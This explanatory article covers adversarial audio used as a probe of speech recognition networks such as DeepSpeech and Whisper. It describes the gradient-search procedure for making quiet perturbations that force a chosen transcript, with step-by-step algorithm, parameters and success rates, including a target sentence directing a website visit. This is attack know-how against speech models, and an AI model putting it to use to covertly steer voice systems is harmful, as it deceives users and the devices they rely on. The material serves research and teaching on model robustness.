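# Adversarial audio as a probe of what a speech recognition network has learned

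## How a speech recogniser turns sound into text, and what a test sound can reveal

A speech recogniser turns recorded speech into text. Current recognisers rely on a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers set by training on recordings. Training can produce a network that transcribes very well, but it doesn't explain how the network does so. Researchers can learn more by feeding the network sounds that would hardly ever occur in ordinary use and recording its response. A sound made or altered for this purpose is called a probe. Some probes are ordinary recordings with an adversarial perturbation, a small change, found by search, that makes the transcript wrong but leaves the recording sounding much the same to a listener. Researchers make other probes by removing part of a recording, or by starting from noise and reshaping it until it excites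 some part of the network or reproduces the network's internal activity.

Much of the work on such sounds began as security research. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, showed that a quiet addition to a recording could make DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser, output any phrase they chose. Such sounds are also evidence about what the network has learned, but interpreting them requires some knowledge of a recogniser's inputs and outputs.

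### From waveform to spectrogram

A half-second recording of someone saying "hello" reaches the recogniser as a waveform, a list of air-pressure readings. At the common rate of 16,000 readings a second, the recording contains 8,000 of them. A single reading means little, because speech sounds differ mostly in how their energy is spread over frequencies. This pattern shifts within hundredths of a second, so most recognisers cut the waveform into short slices, or frames, and analyse each one separately. Whisper, the recogniser that Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), uses 25-millisecond frames and starts a new one every 10 milliseconds. Each frame therefore holds 400 readings and shares 240 of them with the next, and "hello" yields about fifty frames.

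*Optimizing Multi-Stuttered Speech Classification* (2024) sets out the analysis of a frame step by step. A window function fades the frame at both ends, so that the cut itself adds no click. A Fourier transform then gives X(f, τ), the strength of frequency f in frame τ. Next, a bank of overlapping triangular filters adds up the energy in each frequency band. In the usual notation,

Y_m(τ) = Σ_f |X(f, τ)|² · M_m(f),

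where M_m(f) is the weight of filter m at frequency f. The bands follow the mel scale, which approximates how listeners judge pitch: narrow bands at low frequencies, wide ones at high frequencies. A logarithm, S(m, τ) = log Y_m(τ), finally compresses the range between loud and soft. The outcome is a log-mel spectrogram, a table of the energy in each band at each moment. Whisper uses 80 bands, so "hello" becomes a table of roughly 80 by 50 numbers.

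DeepSpeech then applies a second transform across the bands of each frame and keeps 26 numbers, the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, as Markert, Parracone and colleagues describe in *Visualizing Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022). Low coefficients capture the broad shape of the spectrum, and high ones capture the finer ripples in it. In an article for *ERCIM News*, Markert likens this kind of processing to the way the inner ear passes sound to the brain.

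The choice of input limits what a network can respond to. Turning a waveform upside down, so that every reading changes sign, does not change the strength of any frequency. The spectrogram is therefore identical, although the difference between the two waveforms is twice as large as the recording. A network that receives only the spectrogram cannot react to this change, but the loss is harmless because listeners don't notice the change either. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) does not use a spectrogram. Its network takes the raw waveform, and seven layers of learned filters reduce it to one list of numbers about every 20 milliseconds, each computed from 25 milliseconds of sound.

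The sound then passes through a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer combines numbers from the layer below into a single number, its activation. Activations in the upper layers depend on much of the surrounding sound. For each frame, DeepSpeech also receives the nine frames before it and the nine after it (19 frames of 26 numbers, or 494 numbers in all), and a recurrent layer carries information forward from earlier frames. In Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, transformer layers let each time step draw on every other one. A change to the sound at one moment can therefore alter activations at other moments.

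### Three kinds of output

The simplest output is one score for each word on a fixed list. The network takes a clip of about a second, converts its scores into probabilities, and picks the word with the highest one. Training clips often come from Google's Speech Commands dataset, whose second version contains 105,829 clips of 35 words from 2,618 speakers, according to *Continual Learning for Acoustic Event Classification* (2025). *Speech Commands* (2018), which introduced the dataset, lists digits, commands such as "stop", and words like "tree", which is included because it sounds similar to a target word and so tests whether a model can tell the two apart. *Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances* (2019) used a classifier trained on such clips to study what a network "listens to", starting from noise and adjusting it towards a chosen class. A word classifier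 suits this work because each word has a single score to increase. However, unless the list includes an entry for "none of these", the network must assign every sound, even hiss, to some word.

Whole sentences do not fit on a list. A CTC model (the letters stand for connectionist temporal classification) instead gives, for every frame, a probability for each character and for a blank, a symbol that stands for no character. Two rules then convert a string of frame symbols into text: merge neighbouring repeats, and after that delete the blanks. Suppose the most probable symbols over nine frames, with an underscore for the blank, are

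hheel_llo.

Merging repeats gives "hel_lo", and deleting the blank gives "hello". The order matters because deleting the blank first would let all three l's merge into one, giving "helo". Hannun (2017) uses the same two spellings in *Sequence Modeling With CTC* to explain why the blank is needed, since without it merging would reduce every doubled letter to a single one.

Many other strings lead to the same word. "hhhel_loo" and "h_eel_l_o" also reduce to "hello", and a count of all the possibilities at nine frames gives 286. For 100 frames and a transcript of 50 characters with no doubled letters, Hannun's formula gives a number of the order of 10^40. The probability of a transcript is the sum over all strings that reduce to it:

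P(transcript | sound) = Σ over strings a of Π_t p_t(a_t),

where p_t(a_t) is the probability of symbol a_t at frame t. This sum has a practical consequence. Imagine two frames, each with probability 0.6 for the blank and 0.4 for "a". The single most probable string is two blanks, at 0.36, which reads as silence. But "aa", "a_" and "_a" all reduce to "a", and together they reach 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.64. A greedy decoder, which takes the best symbol at each frame, outputs nothing here; a decoder that adds up strings outputs "a". The network's activations are identical in both cases, so an experimenter who reports a changed transcript also has to report the decoder. DeepSpeech complicates matters further with a separate language model, which tidies the characters into properly formatted text.

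Whisper is an encoder-decoder model. The encoder turns the spectrogram into a series of internal vectors, and the decoder then writes the text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) condenses this into two formulas:

h = E(A), and p_i = P(y_i | y_<i, h, c).

A is the spectrogram, h is the encoded sound, y_<i is the tokens written so far, and c is a short prompt that specifies details such as the language and the task. Each new token depends on the sound and the earlier text.

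A CTC model lacks that second dependence. Given the sound, it scores the symbol at each frame independently of the symbols at other frames, although the activations behind those scores share context. Hannun gives the example of a recording of "triple A", which could equally well be transcribed as "AAA". After an initial "A", the next letter should be another "A" and hardly ever an "r", but CTC cannot express this. A decoder that conditions on its own text can, but it can also write things that the sound does not contain. Radford and colleagues observed that early Whisper models inserted plausible but almost always wrong speakers' names, because many training transcripts included names that could rarely be inferred from the audio. Brief further training removed the behaviour. A probe may therefore change an encoder-decoder model's transcript by disturbing the encoding of the sound or by causing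 the decoder to continue the text differently.

Some recent systems make it easier to separate these influences. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes two recognisers that start from the same kind of pretrained encoder. One adds a single layer trained with CTC, and the other adds a transformer decoder.

### Measuring the transcript and the perturbation

Word error rate measures the damage to a transcript as the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. If the reference is "turn the kitchen light on" and the output is "turn a kitchen light", one substitution and one deletion in five words give a rate of 40 per cent. Insertions can push the rate above 100 per cent. For a targeted perturbation, which is designed to produce a transcript chosen in advance, researchers also compute the rate against the chosen transcript, where a low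 rate means success.

Word error rate does not take meaning into account, so writing "twenty" for "20" counts as much as mishearing a word. When Radford and colleagues standardised such details, word error rates fell by up to half on several datasets. Without this step, researchers running a probing experiment could mistake a change in formatting for a change in recognition.

Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) maintain the *Open ASR Leaderboard*, which compares speech recognisers on a collection of test sets. In March 2026, the best system had an average word error rate of 5.42 per cent on short English recordings, and Whisper's large-v3 model had 7.44 per cent. CTC is still common among the open models. Of the 78 decoders they count in that group, 32 are transformer decoders like Whisper's, 26 are CTC outputs and 12 are language models first trained on text. The other eight are transducers,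 which work through the frames as CTC does but also take account of the text so far. The best CTC model ranks 34th, at 7.40 per cent, but it transcribes nearly nineteen times as fast as Whisper large-v3.

*Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) reports a different ranking. After further training, CTC models came first, with a median character error rate (the same count, over characters) of 12.0 against 14.8 for encoder-decoder models. Those CTC models had also covered the most languages before that training, so their lead may not be due to the decoder. Only one pair of models shared a pretrained encoder, and before any further training they scored 28.5 with CTC and 27.8 with a language-model decoder. That single comparison suggests that the encoder, where most internal probing takes place, matters more than the decoder.

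For the size of a perturbation the usual measure is the signal-to-noise ratio. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, define it as

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(‖x‖² / ‖δ‖²),

where x is the recording, δ the perturbation, and ‖·‖² the energy, that is, the sum of the squared readings. Their main experiments use 30 decibels. At that level the perturbation has a thousandth of the recording's energy, and its readings are typically about 3 per cent as large. Higher ratios mean quieter perturbations.

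Carlini and Wagner also report decibels, but they compare the largest reading in the perturbation with the largest in the recording, so one scale can't be converted into the other. A click that lasts one reading and is as tall as the recording's peak measures 0 decibels on their scale. If the recording is half a second of speech whose typical reading is a fifth of the peak, the same click gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 25 decibels. Neither figure measures whether a person can hear the change.

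### Training before transcripts

Many recognisers in these experiments began with self-supervised pretraining, in which the network learns from recordings without transcripts by predicting hidden parts from the rest. Baevski and colleagues hid about half of the time steps, in stretches averaging 299 milliseconds, and trained the network to pick the true content of each hidden step from a set that also held 100 distractors from the same recording. They then added an output layer and trained with CTC on transcribed speech. After pretraining on 53,200 hours of audio, the network needed only ten minutes of transcribed speech to reach a word error rate of 4.8 per cent on the cleaner part of LibriSpeech, a standard set of audiobook readings, and 8.2 per cent on the harder part, with a separate language model assisting the decoder. Ten minutes of transcribed speech can hardly have taught the network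 the structure of speech, so much of what it computes must come from pretraining. HuBERT, Data2Vec and WavLM, three other networks that Olivier and colleagues tested, were pretrained in a similar way, but with different prediction tasks. Whisper was instead trained on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the internet.

### Sensitivity and invariance

A speech recognition network is sensitive to a change in a sound if the change alters its response, and invariant to the change otherwise. An experimenter can search for small changes that alter the response or large changes that leave it the same.

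*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines this distinction precisely for image classifiers. For a given input and layer, the pre-image is the set of all inputs that produce the same activations at that layer. Later layers cannot distinguish between these inputs. The set of inputs with the same final scores is larger, and the set that receives the same answer is larger still. Errors are defined by comparing the network with a person, or some other authority on what the input really is. The network is too sensitive if its answer changes when the person's does not, and too invariant if the person's answer changes but the network's activations or answer stay the same.

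A toy layer with three inputs and two units shows both properties. Let h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x2 + x3, and let the output be "yes" when h2 − h1 > 0.9 and "no" otherwise.

| Change to the input | x1, x2, x3 | h1 | h2 | h2 − h1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2, 1, 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | yes |
| add (5, −5, 5) | 7, −4, 8 | 3 | 4 | 1 | yes |
| add (0.1, 0, −0.1) | 2.1, 1, 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 0.8 | no |
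| add (1, 0, 1) | 3, 1, 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | yes |

Adding (5, −5, 5) does not change the layer's output, because the fives cancel in both sums. This is despite the added signal having an energy of 75 against the input's 14, a signal-to-noise ratio of about −7 decibels. Any multiple of (1, −1, 1) would also cancel, and because the layer turns three numbers into two, there must be at least one such direction. Adding (0.1, 0, −0.1) flips the answer at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 28 decibels, close to the level in the experiments of Olivier and colleagues.

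Since h2 − h1 equals x3 − x1, the decision depends on the gap between the outer numbers, and the smallest change that flips it moves those two in opposite directions. The flip therefore indicates what the decision uses, while the cancelled direction indicates what the layer has discarded. Both findings are more local in a real network, because its layers are not plain sums and a direction that works for one recording may fail for the next.

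Adding (1, 0, 1) changes both activations but not the answer, so two inputs can produce the same output with different activations inside the network. Researchers therefore synthesise model metamers, sounds that reproduce a recording's activations at a chosen layer, to test that layer directly instead of relying on a matching transcript.

A recogniser needs both invariance and sensitivity. It should give the same text for a different speaker or a louder voice, and it should respond to the brief difference in sound between "bad" and "pad". Only a listener's judgement shows which sensitivities and invariances are misplaced. Correcting one kind of error does not correct the other. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that image classifiers trained to withstand small perturbations became more vulnerable to changes that altered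 the true content but left the output the same.

### What accuracy leaves open

A speech recogniser can be right for a reason its users would not guess. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes Radio Rex, a celluloid toy dog of the 1920s that moved when acoustic energy at 500 hertz released a spring. That frequency is near the lowest resonance of the vowel in "Rex", so an owner who only ever called the dog's name would have found the toy fairly accurate. A plain 500-hertz tone would have been a better test, because it would have moved the dog without anyone saying its name.

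Accuracy is an average over recordings that people happened to make. Those recordings rarely include perturbations found by search, or strange sounds that produce the same activations as a recording. Suppose that x2 equalled 1 in every ordinary input to the toy layer. A second network that output "yes" when x3 − x1·x2 > 0.9 would then match the original on every test, however many ordinary inputs the tester collected.

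Training for accuracy does not ensure that a classifier uses every relevant cue. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the standard objective rewards a classifier for predicting the label, which it can do once it has learned enough cues. In one experiment, they trained a network to tell which of two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10, a point lay on. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy, but they could still move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one, along directions they constructed, without changing its prediction.

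Two speech recognisers that perform equally well on one set of ordinary recordings can differ widely on others. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with a wav2vec 2.0 model that had the same word error rate, 2.7 per cent, on the cleaner LibriSpeech test. Across thirteen other test sets, the wav2vec 2.0 model averaged 29.3 per cent and Whisper 12.8. But those sets also consist of ordinary recordings, so Whisper's lower average does not show how small a change to a particular recording would alter its transcript, or how large a change would leave the transcript the same.

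## Finding the smallest change that alters the transcript

No formula gives the smallest change that alters a transcript, so researchers have to search for it. They cannot try every possibility, because even if each of the 16,000 readings in a one-second recording could only go up or down by one fixed amount, there would be 2^16,000 combinations. Instead, they use the slope of each operation between the waveform and the output probabilities. One backward pass through the network combines these slopes into a gradient, which has one number for each reading. From that number, researchers can tell whether raising or lowering the reading slightly would move the output towards a chosen text, and how quickly.

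### The objective and the steps

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, searched for perturbations to Whisper's input with this objective:

minimise L(f(x + δ), y_target) + c‖δ‖², subject to ‖δ‖∞ < ε.

As in the signal-to-noise ratio, x is the recording, δ the perturbation and ‖δ‖² its energy; f is the network and y_target the target text. The loss L measures how far the output is from that text. For a CTC model, it is the negative logarithm of the target's probability. For an encoder-decoder model, it is the average negative log-probability of the target's tokens, each given the target tokens before it. The constant c sets how much quietness matters relative to reaching the target. ‖δ‖∞ is the size of the largest reading in δ, and ε is the limit on it. This limit rules out a short loud click, which the energy term alone would allow.

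The search then runs as follows.

1. Set δ to zero and ε to a generous value.
2. Feed x + δ to the network and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to every reading of δ, back through the network and the spectrogram. The network's weights stay fixed.
4. Move δ a small step against the gradient.
5. Clip δ, so that any reading beyond ε or −ε returns to the limit.
6. If the decoder now outputs the target text, save δ and reduce ε. Return to step 2 until the steps run out.

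Olivier and Raj started at ε = 0.1, a signal-to-noise ratio of about 15 decibels, and multiplied ε by 0.7 after each success, up to eight times. They allowed 2,000 steps, which took about 25 minutes per recording for the medium-sized Whisper model.

The toy layer described earlier outputs "yes" when x3 − x1 exceeds 0.9. The input (2, 1, 3) has a gap of 1. To reach "no", the search follows the gradient, raising x1 and lowering x3. With steps of 0.02, the gap shrinks to 0.96, 0.92 and 0.88, and the answer flips at δ = (0.06, 0, −0.06). Reducing the limit ε from 0.1 to 0.07 changes nothing, since δ already fits. At the next limit, 0.049, clipping holds the gap at 0.902 and the answer remains "yes". The search therefore ends with a change of 0.06 per input, although 0.05 would have been enough. Every distortion that researchers report for a real recogniser is likewise an upper limit on the smallest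 change, and a better search may lower it.

An untargeted search uses the same steps to raise the loss on the correct transcript. The usual method, projected gradient descent, sets a limit on the size of the perturbation in advance and brings δ back within it after every step. Olivier and Raj needed only 200 steps and two minutes for this search, because any wrong text counts as a success.

### From similar-sounding targets to any phrase

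The search works on a loss because transcripts change in jumps. A tiny change to one reading normally leaves every word as it was, so the word error rate has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, replaced it with a smooth quantity that stays close to it:

P(g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ) < γ) · ℓ(ŷ, y).

In this product, g(x, y) is the network's score for the correct transcript, g(x, ŷ) is its score for a competing one, ℓ is the word error rate between the two, and γ is a random number from the standard normal distribution. If the correct transcript scores 2 higher than the competing one, the probability is about 0.02. It reaches 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as the competing transcript's lead grows, so even a small step measurably changes it.

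Cisse and colleagues tried this on a CTC model with seven recurrent layers. In untargeted searches on 2,620 LibriSpeech recordings, their smallest perturbations caused 2.3 times the word error rate of perturbations found with the ordinary CTC loss. About 100 listeners compared 100 altered recordings with the originals and told them apart 53.73 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50. With at least nine listeners per recording, the excess is about two standard errors, so a few of the changes may have been faintly audible, although Cisse and colleagues treat the altered and original recordings as indistinguishable.

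Targeted searches were less successful. For a recording of "a great saint saint Francis Xavier" and the similar-sounding target "a green thank saint frenzier", the network produced "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". When the target sounded very different from the original, the transcript became wrong but was not close to the target. These results could have suggested that a speech network organises its outputs by sound, so that a small change to the audio can only produce a similar-sounding transcript.

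Carlini and Wagner removed the restriction a few months later. They took the first 100 test recordings of Common Voice, a collection of read sentences, and chose ten incorrect transcripts at random for each. An attempt counted only if DeepSpeech's output matched the target exactly. All of them succeeded within 5,000 steps. The mean distortion was −31 decibels on their scale of peak readings, with 95 per cent of distortions between −15 and −45 decibels. The networks in the two experiments were not identical, but both were recurrent CTC models, so the phonetic restriction most likely came from the earlier search.

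Carlini and Wagner then varied the task:

| Starting sound | Target | Distortion | Peak relative to the recording's |
|---|---|---|---|
| speech | random sentence | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| speech, refined loss | random sentence | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| speech | 50 characters per second | −18 dB | 13% |
| classical music | sentence | −20 dB | 10% |
| speech | no text | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

The refined loss stops optimizing characters that are already correct. If the output is "ABCX" and the target is "ABCD", the CTC loss still rewards making the "A" more certain. Carlini and Wagner took the frame-by-frame string from a first solution, held it fixed, and used a loss that drops to zero at each frame once the wanted character is the most likely one. They also gave each frame its own weight, because some characters were harder to produce than others. The result was quieter, but the method worked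 reliably only with greedy decoding. A decoder that weighed several strings often gave a text that only came close to the target.

Each additional character in the target raised the perturbation's peak by about 0.1 decibels, so 50 more characters would raise it by a factor of about 1.8. A given target was easier to produce from a longer recording. Carlini and Wagner explain this partly by their results for silence, which showed that the search can suppress speech with very quiet changes. In a long recording, it can therefore keep the useful sounds and silence the rest. In a short one, it has to create characters that have no counterpart in the speech. Music has no speech sounds to reuse, and it required a louder perturbation and up to 20,000 steps.

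In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) hid the perturbation under louder parts of the recording and kept the success rate at 100 per cent on full sentences.

### Does near-linearity explain the perturbations?

Carlini and Wagner also tested an explanation from image research, which they attribute to Goodfellow and co-authors: small perturbations work because networks are nearly linear close to any given input. If that is so, then

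L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ_i g_i δ_i,

where g_i is the gradient for reading i. With every |δ_i| limited to ε, the best choice is to move each reading by the full ε against the sign of its gradient, which lowers the loss by ε · Σ_i |g_i|. A second of sound contributes 16,000 terms to this sum, so changes that are individually tiny can add up to a large effect. The fast gradient sign method makes exactly this move, in a single step, and it works well on images.

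A single fast gradient step never produced a chosen sentence on DeepSpeech. Carlini and Wagner plotted the CTC loss along two straight lines from the same recording, one in the fast gradient direction and one towards a perturbation they already knew worked. The loss fell faster in the gradient direction at first but then levelled off. The loss along the other line kept falling to about 10, below which the network transcribed the chosen sentence. They attributed this to the computation of the cepstral coefficients and the many passes through the recurrent layer, and concluded that linearity does not hold for audio.

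That conclusion is broader than the evidence. The plot follows one recording through one network, and the gradient did predict the loss correctly near the starting point. Single steps were also enough to cause untargeted errors, although iterated searches did so with less distortion. The result does count against near-linearity as an explanation of targeted perturbations, which lie too far from the recording for the gradient at the starting point to predict the loss. It leaves open whether near-linearity explains untargeted ones. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, base their analysis of current recognisers on the same linear approximation. They argue that it holds at the noise level they used, but they cite earlier work for this rather than measuring it. Their search took 50 steps and recomputed the gradient at each.

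### Whisper and other current recognisers

Whisper learned from far more speech than DeepSpeech and is much more resistant to ordinary noise, so one might expect it to withstand perturbations found by search as well. Olivier and Raj tested this with 75 LibriSpeech recordings for the untargeted search and 17 for the targeted one. Their target was always the same sentence, an instruction to open a website. The results for the multilingual models were:

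| Whisper model | Word error rate, unaltered | With random noise at 0 dB | Untargeted search at 40 dB | Target reached | Mean signal-to-noise ratio, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 14 of 17 | 36.6 dB |
| base | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% | 13 of 17 | 35.1 dB |
| small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 9 of 17 | 32.0 dB |
| medium | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 11 of 17 | 29.5 dB |
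| large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 14 of 17 | 26.6 dB |

Random noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels has as much energy as the speech. Perturbations found by search at 40 decibels have a ten-thousandth of that energy, yet they did slightly more damage to every Whisper model. A transformer trained only on LibriSpeech did about as badly as Whisper small on the searched perturbations, with a word error rate of 63.2 per cent against 61.5, but it did much worse on random noise, with 89.1 per cent against 52.0. Varied training data had given Whisper resistance to random noise but hardly any to the most damaging perturbations.

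The targeted figures are less certain because, with only 17 recordings, one success changes the rate by six points. Olivier and Raj also state that they counted only perturbations quieter than 30 decibels as successes, but the averages for the two largest models are inconsistent with this. Targeted perturbations succeeded more often on the four English-only models, at rates between 76 and 100 per cent at around 40 decibels.

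Searches from 2026 confirm the untargeted result on newer networks. Nafez and colleagues kept the perturbation 27 decibels below the recording, at about a five-hundredth of its energy, and tested recordings in three languages. On Polish speech, the word error rate of Whisper large-v3-turbo rose from 13.4 to 128.0 per cent and that of Whisper medium from 15.3 to 118.1. The rate also rose for two networks with CTC outputs, from 18.8 to 102.0 per cent for a multilingual wav2vec 2.0 and from 12.9 to 104.7 for MMS-1B, which Meta trained on many languages. The perturbation amounted to a steady hiss, possibly audible in pauses, and a standard measure of intelligibility stayed at 0.97 out of 1. The researchers did not try to produce chosen sentences, so these figures don't measure how easily one could steer large-v3-turbo towards a particular transcript.

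The errors depended on the type of output. In one example from Nafez and colleagues, Whisper transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a train arriving ten minutes late as a credit to a volunteer subtitling community, followed by thanks for watching. They explain that when the encoded sound becomes unreliable, Whisper's decoder can continue with fluent text it learned in training, or fall into a loop. CTC models instead broke words into fragments, so the Polish "zbiory" became "z biory". Nafez and colleagues illustrate this difference with sample transcripts but give no counts. It does fit the way the two outputs work, since a CTC model cannot write more symbols than there are frames.

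Whisper's decoder also has a weak point that DeepSpeech lacks, a single token that ends the transcript. To remove all text from a CTC output such as DeepSpeech's, a perturbation has to affect every frame that would give a character. Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, studied sounds that make Whisper produce its end token too early. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, included a method of this kind in a comparison of several searches on Whisper small. It raised the word error rate on LibriSpeech from 4.75 to 99.5 per cent, close to the 100 per cent of an empty transcript. Projected gradient descent reached 61.1 per cent, a variant that averages gradients over successive steps reached 77.7, and a method that aims to make the decoder write at length reached 39.5. The network was the same throughout, so the error rate depends on the search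 as well as the network.

### When the search succeeds

A successful search shows that a small change in one particular direction, starting from one recording, alters the network's output. The perturbation may not resemble the feature that the network uses to recognise a word, as an extension of the toy layer shows. Let the output depend on x3 − x1 − 50·x4, where the new input x4 is zero in every ordinary recording. The quietest perturbation that flips the answer puts 99.9 per cent of its energy into x4, raising it by 0.002, even though the answers for ordinary recordings depend only on x1 and x3. A gradient measures how strongly a change in each input would affect the output, so it can be large for an input that carries no information in ordinary recordings.

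In a real recogniser, the change may not affect how the network recognises speech sounds. Multilingual Whisper models first identify the language, and Olivier and Raj targeted only that stage. At 45 decibels and after only 30 search steps, making Whisper medium identify the wrong language raised the word error rate above 100 per cent for Armenian and Lithuanian. Someone who saw only the damaged transcripts could easily have looked for the cause in how the network handles vowels and consonants. The Portuguese subtitle credit poses a similar problem, because its words reflect the decoder's training text and nothing in the perturbation resembles them.

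The directions can also be fragile. Carlini and Wagner found that faint random noise, too weak to change the transcripts of ordinary recordings, stopped their quietest perturbations from producing the target text. Making a perturbation withstand noise at −30 decibels required about 10 decibels more distortion, and making it survive MP3 compression required about 15. The quietest solutions thus lie in small regions around the recording, and their exact shape may depend more on the path of the search than on how the network processes ordinary speech.

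Comparing how much distortion different targets need is more informative than any single success, because the network and the search can stay the same. Making DeepSpeech drop speech took much less distortion than making it produce a chosen sentence, across recordings. Part of this gap still comes from the task, because Carlini and Wagner accepted any mixture of blanks and spaces as silence but required a sentence to be exact. They report that the looser goal improved the result only slightly.

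### When the search fails

A failed search is harder to interpret, because it may have run out of useful gradient or of steps even though a small perturbation exists. Suppose that the toy layer passes its gap through a steep S-shaped curve, tanh(100·(x3 − x1 − 0.9)), and outputs "yes" if the result is positive. The layer gives the same answers as before, and a change of 0.05 in each outer input still flips the original one. At the original input, however, the curve's value is tanh(10), which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 1. The slope, computed as 1 − tanh², is then exactly zero, and the search never moves. This gradient misleadingly suggests that the network is insensitive to small changes, but random changes of up to 0.1 per input would flip the answer about once in eight tries.

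Whisper was a milder case. Olivier and Raj report that the standard targeted search had trouble with it, especially in changing the first token. They doubled that token's weight in the loss, without changing the network, and obtained the success rates given above. The first token was probably harder because the loss scores each later token with the earlier target tokens already in place, so the word patterns the decoder has learned help with the rest of the sentence but not with its beginning.

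Different searches can rank networks in opposite orders. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, ran targeted and untargeted searches on seven recognisers. With five transformer-based networks, the targeted search succeeded on all 100 recordings, at averages of 32 to 40 decibels. It succeeded on 91 per cent with a recurrent CTC model, at 23 decibels, and on 66 per cent with a recurrent encoder-decoder, at 14 decibels. The recurrent networks were less sensitive by this measure, but they made more errors than the transformers under untargeted projected gradient descent. Olivier and Raj could not explain the reversal, though they suspected that encoder-decoder models only seemed more resistant than CTC models, because greater depth makes gradients less useful.

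Several checks can expose a weak search. Researchers can remove the limit on loudness. δ could then replace the recording with one of somebody speaking the target text, so a search that still fails is at fault. They can compare the result with random noise of the same energy, which a working gradient search should easily beat, and they can add steps, vary the starting point or change the loss. They can also search without gradients. Olivier and Raj used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of perturbations, retains those that raise the loss most, and combines and alters them. If such a method beats a gradient search, the gradients were misleading. If it does worse, that is little evidence that the gradients were sound, because searching without them is inefficient in so many dimensions. Olivier and Raj's algorithm added only about 7 to 20 points to the word error rates, at a comparatively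 loud 20 decibels.

*Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison of this kind. Xie and colleagues trained a second network to generate perturbations for three seconds of speech it had not yet received, using only the opening of the recording and a language model's guess at the words to come. At 20 decibels, these perturbations raised the word error rate of wav2vec 2.0 from 2 to 35.6 per cent. Projected gradient descent, which had the whole recording and the correct transcript, raised it less than the generator did whenever the generator could act without delay. Xie and colleagues attribute the generator's advantage to the predicted words, but gradient descent had the actual words, so it more probably stopped well short of the best perturbation.

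Many searches can agree on a misleading result if they share a flaw. Nafez and colleagues trained a version of Whisper medium to resist perturbations and tested it on Polish speech with eight search methods. They ran all eight searches on the original public model and then played the resulting audio to the modified one, which gave word error rates between 22.5 and 26.0 per cent. When they searched on the modified model directly, the rate was 57.5 per cent, so the agreement among the eight methods was not solid evidence of reduced sensitivity. The same caution applies to the results of Liao and colleagues. They used projected gradient descent to make perturbations on the unprotected Whisper small, and these caused a word error rate of only 8.7 per cent in a network trained to resist that method. Another set, made on the same unprotected model by altering speech features and regenerating the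 sound, caused a rate of 71.3 per cent in the resistant network.

Only a proof can show that no small perturbation changes the transcript. Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input before recognition, comes with guarantees for perturbations below a given energy. When Olivier and Raj tried it on Whisper base, the word error rate fell from 90.3 to 35.6 per cent under an untargeted search at 35 decibels, but rose from 3.4 to 9.6 per cent on unaltered recordings. Any such guarantee applies to the network with the noise added, which responds to speech differently from the original.

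## Altering one moment of speech to see what else in the transcript changes

A perturbation spread over a whole recording reveals little about which moments of the speech mattered. Researchers can learn more by altering a single speech sound, cutting the recording short, or playing another sound before the unaltered speech. If words far from the altered moment also change in the transcript, the network used that moment as context for them; if not, it transcribed them without depending on it.

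### Discarding the weakest components

Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, removed parts of the speech instead of adding to it. In the result that gave the paper its title, a recogniser transcribed an altered recording of "no evil" as "Kenansville", a town in Florida. They suspected that recognisers depend on components of speech that listeners can do without, and they could test this using only the transcripts, without a gradient.

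Their method splits a stretch of sound into components, deletes the weakest, and rebuilds the sound from the rest. In one version, the components are pure tones. For N readings x_0 to x_(N−1), the discrete Fourier transform gives

f_k = Σ_n x_n · exp(−2πi·kn/N),

where the size of f_k is the strength of the tone that completes k cycles in the stretch. Setting f_k to zero deletes that tone, and the inverse transform converts the remaining values back into a waveform. The other version, singular spectrum analysis, has no fixed list of components. It derives a set of patterns from the recording itself, and each pattern can contain several frequencies.

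Abdullah and colleagues used binary search to find the smallest deletion that changes the transcript, since deleting too much makes the speech unintelligible to people as well. Suppose a stretch of speech has 1,024 components and the first attempt deletes the weakest 512. If the transcript is now wrong, the next attempt deletes only 256; if it is still right, the next deletes 768. Each attempt halves the remaining range, so ten attempts are enough. The search assumes that once a deletion has made the transcript wrong, every larger deletion will too, which is plausible but not guaranteed for a neural network.

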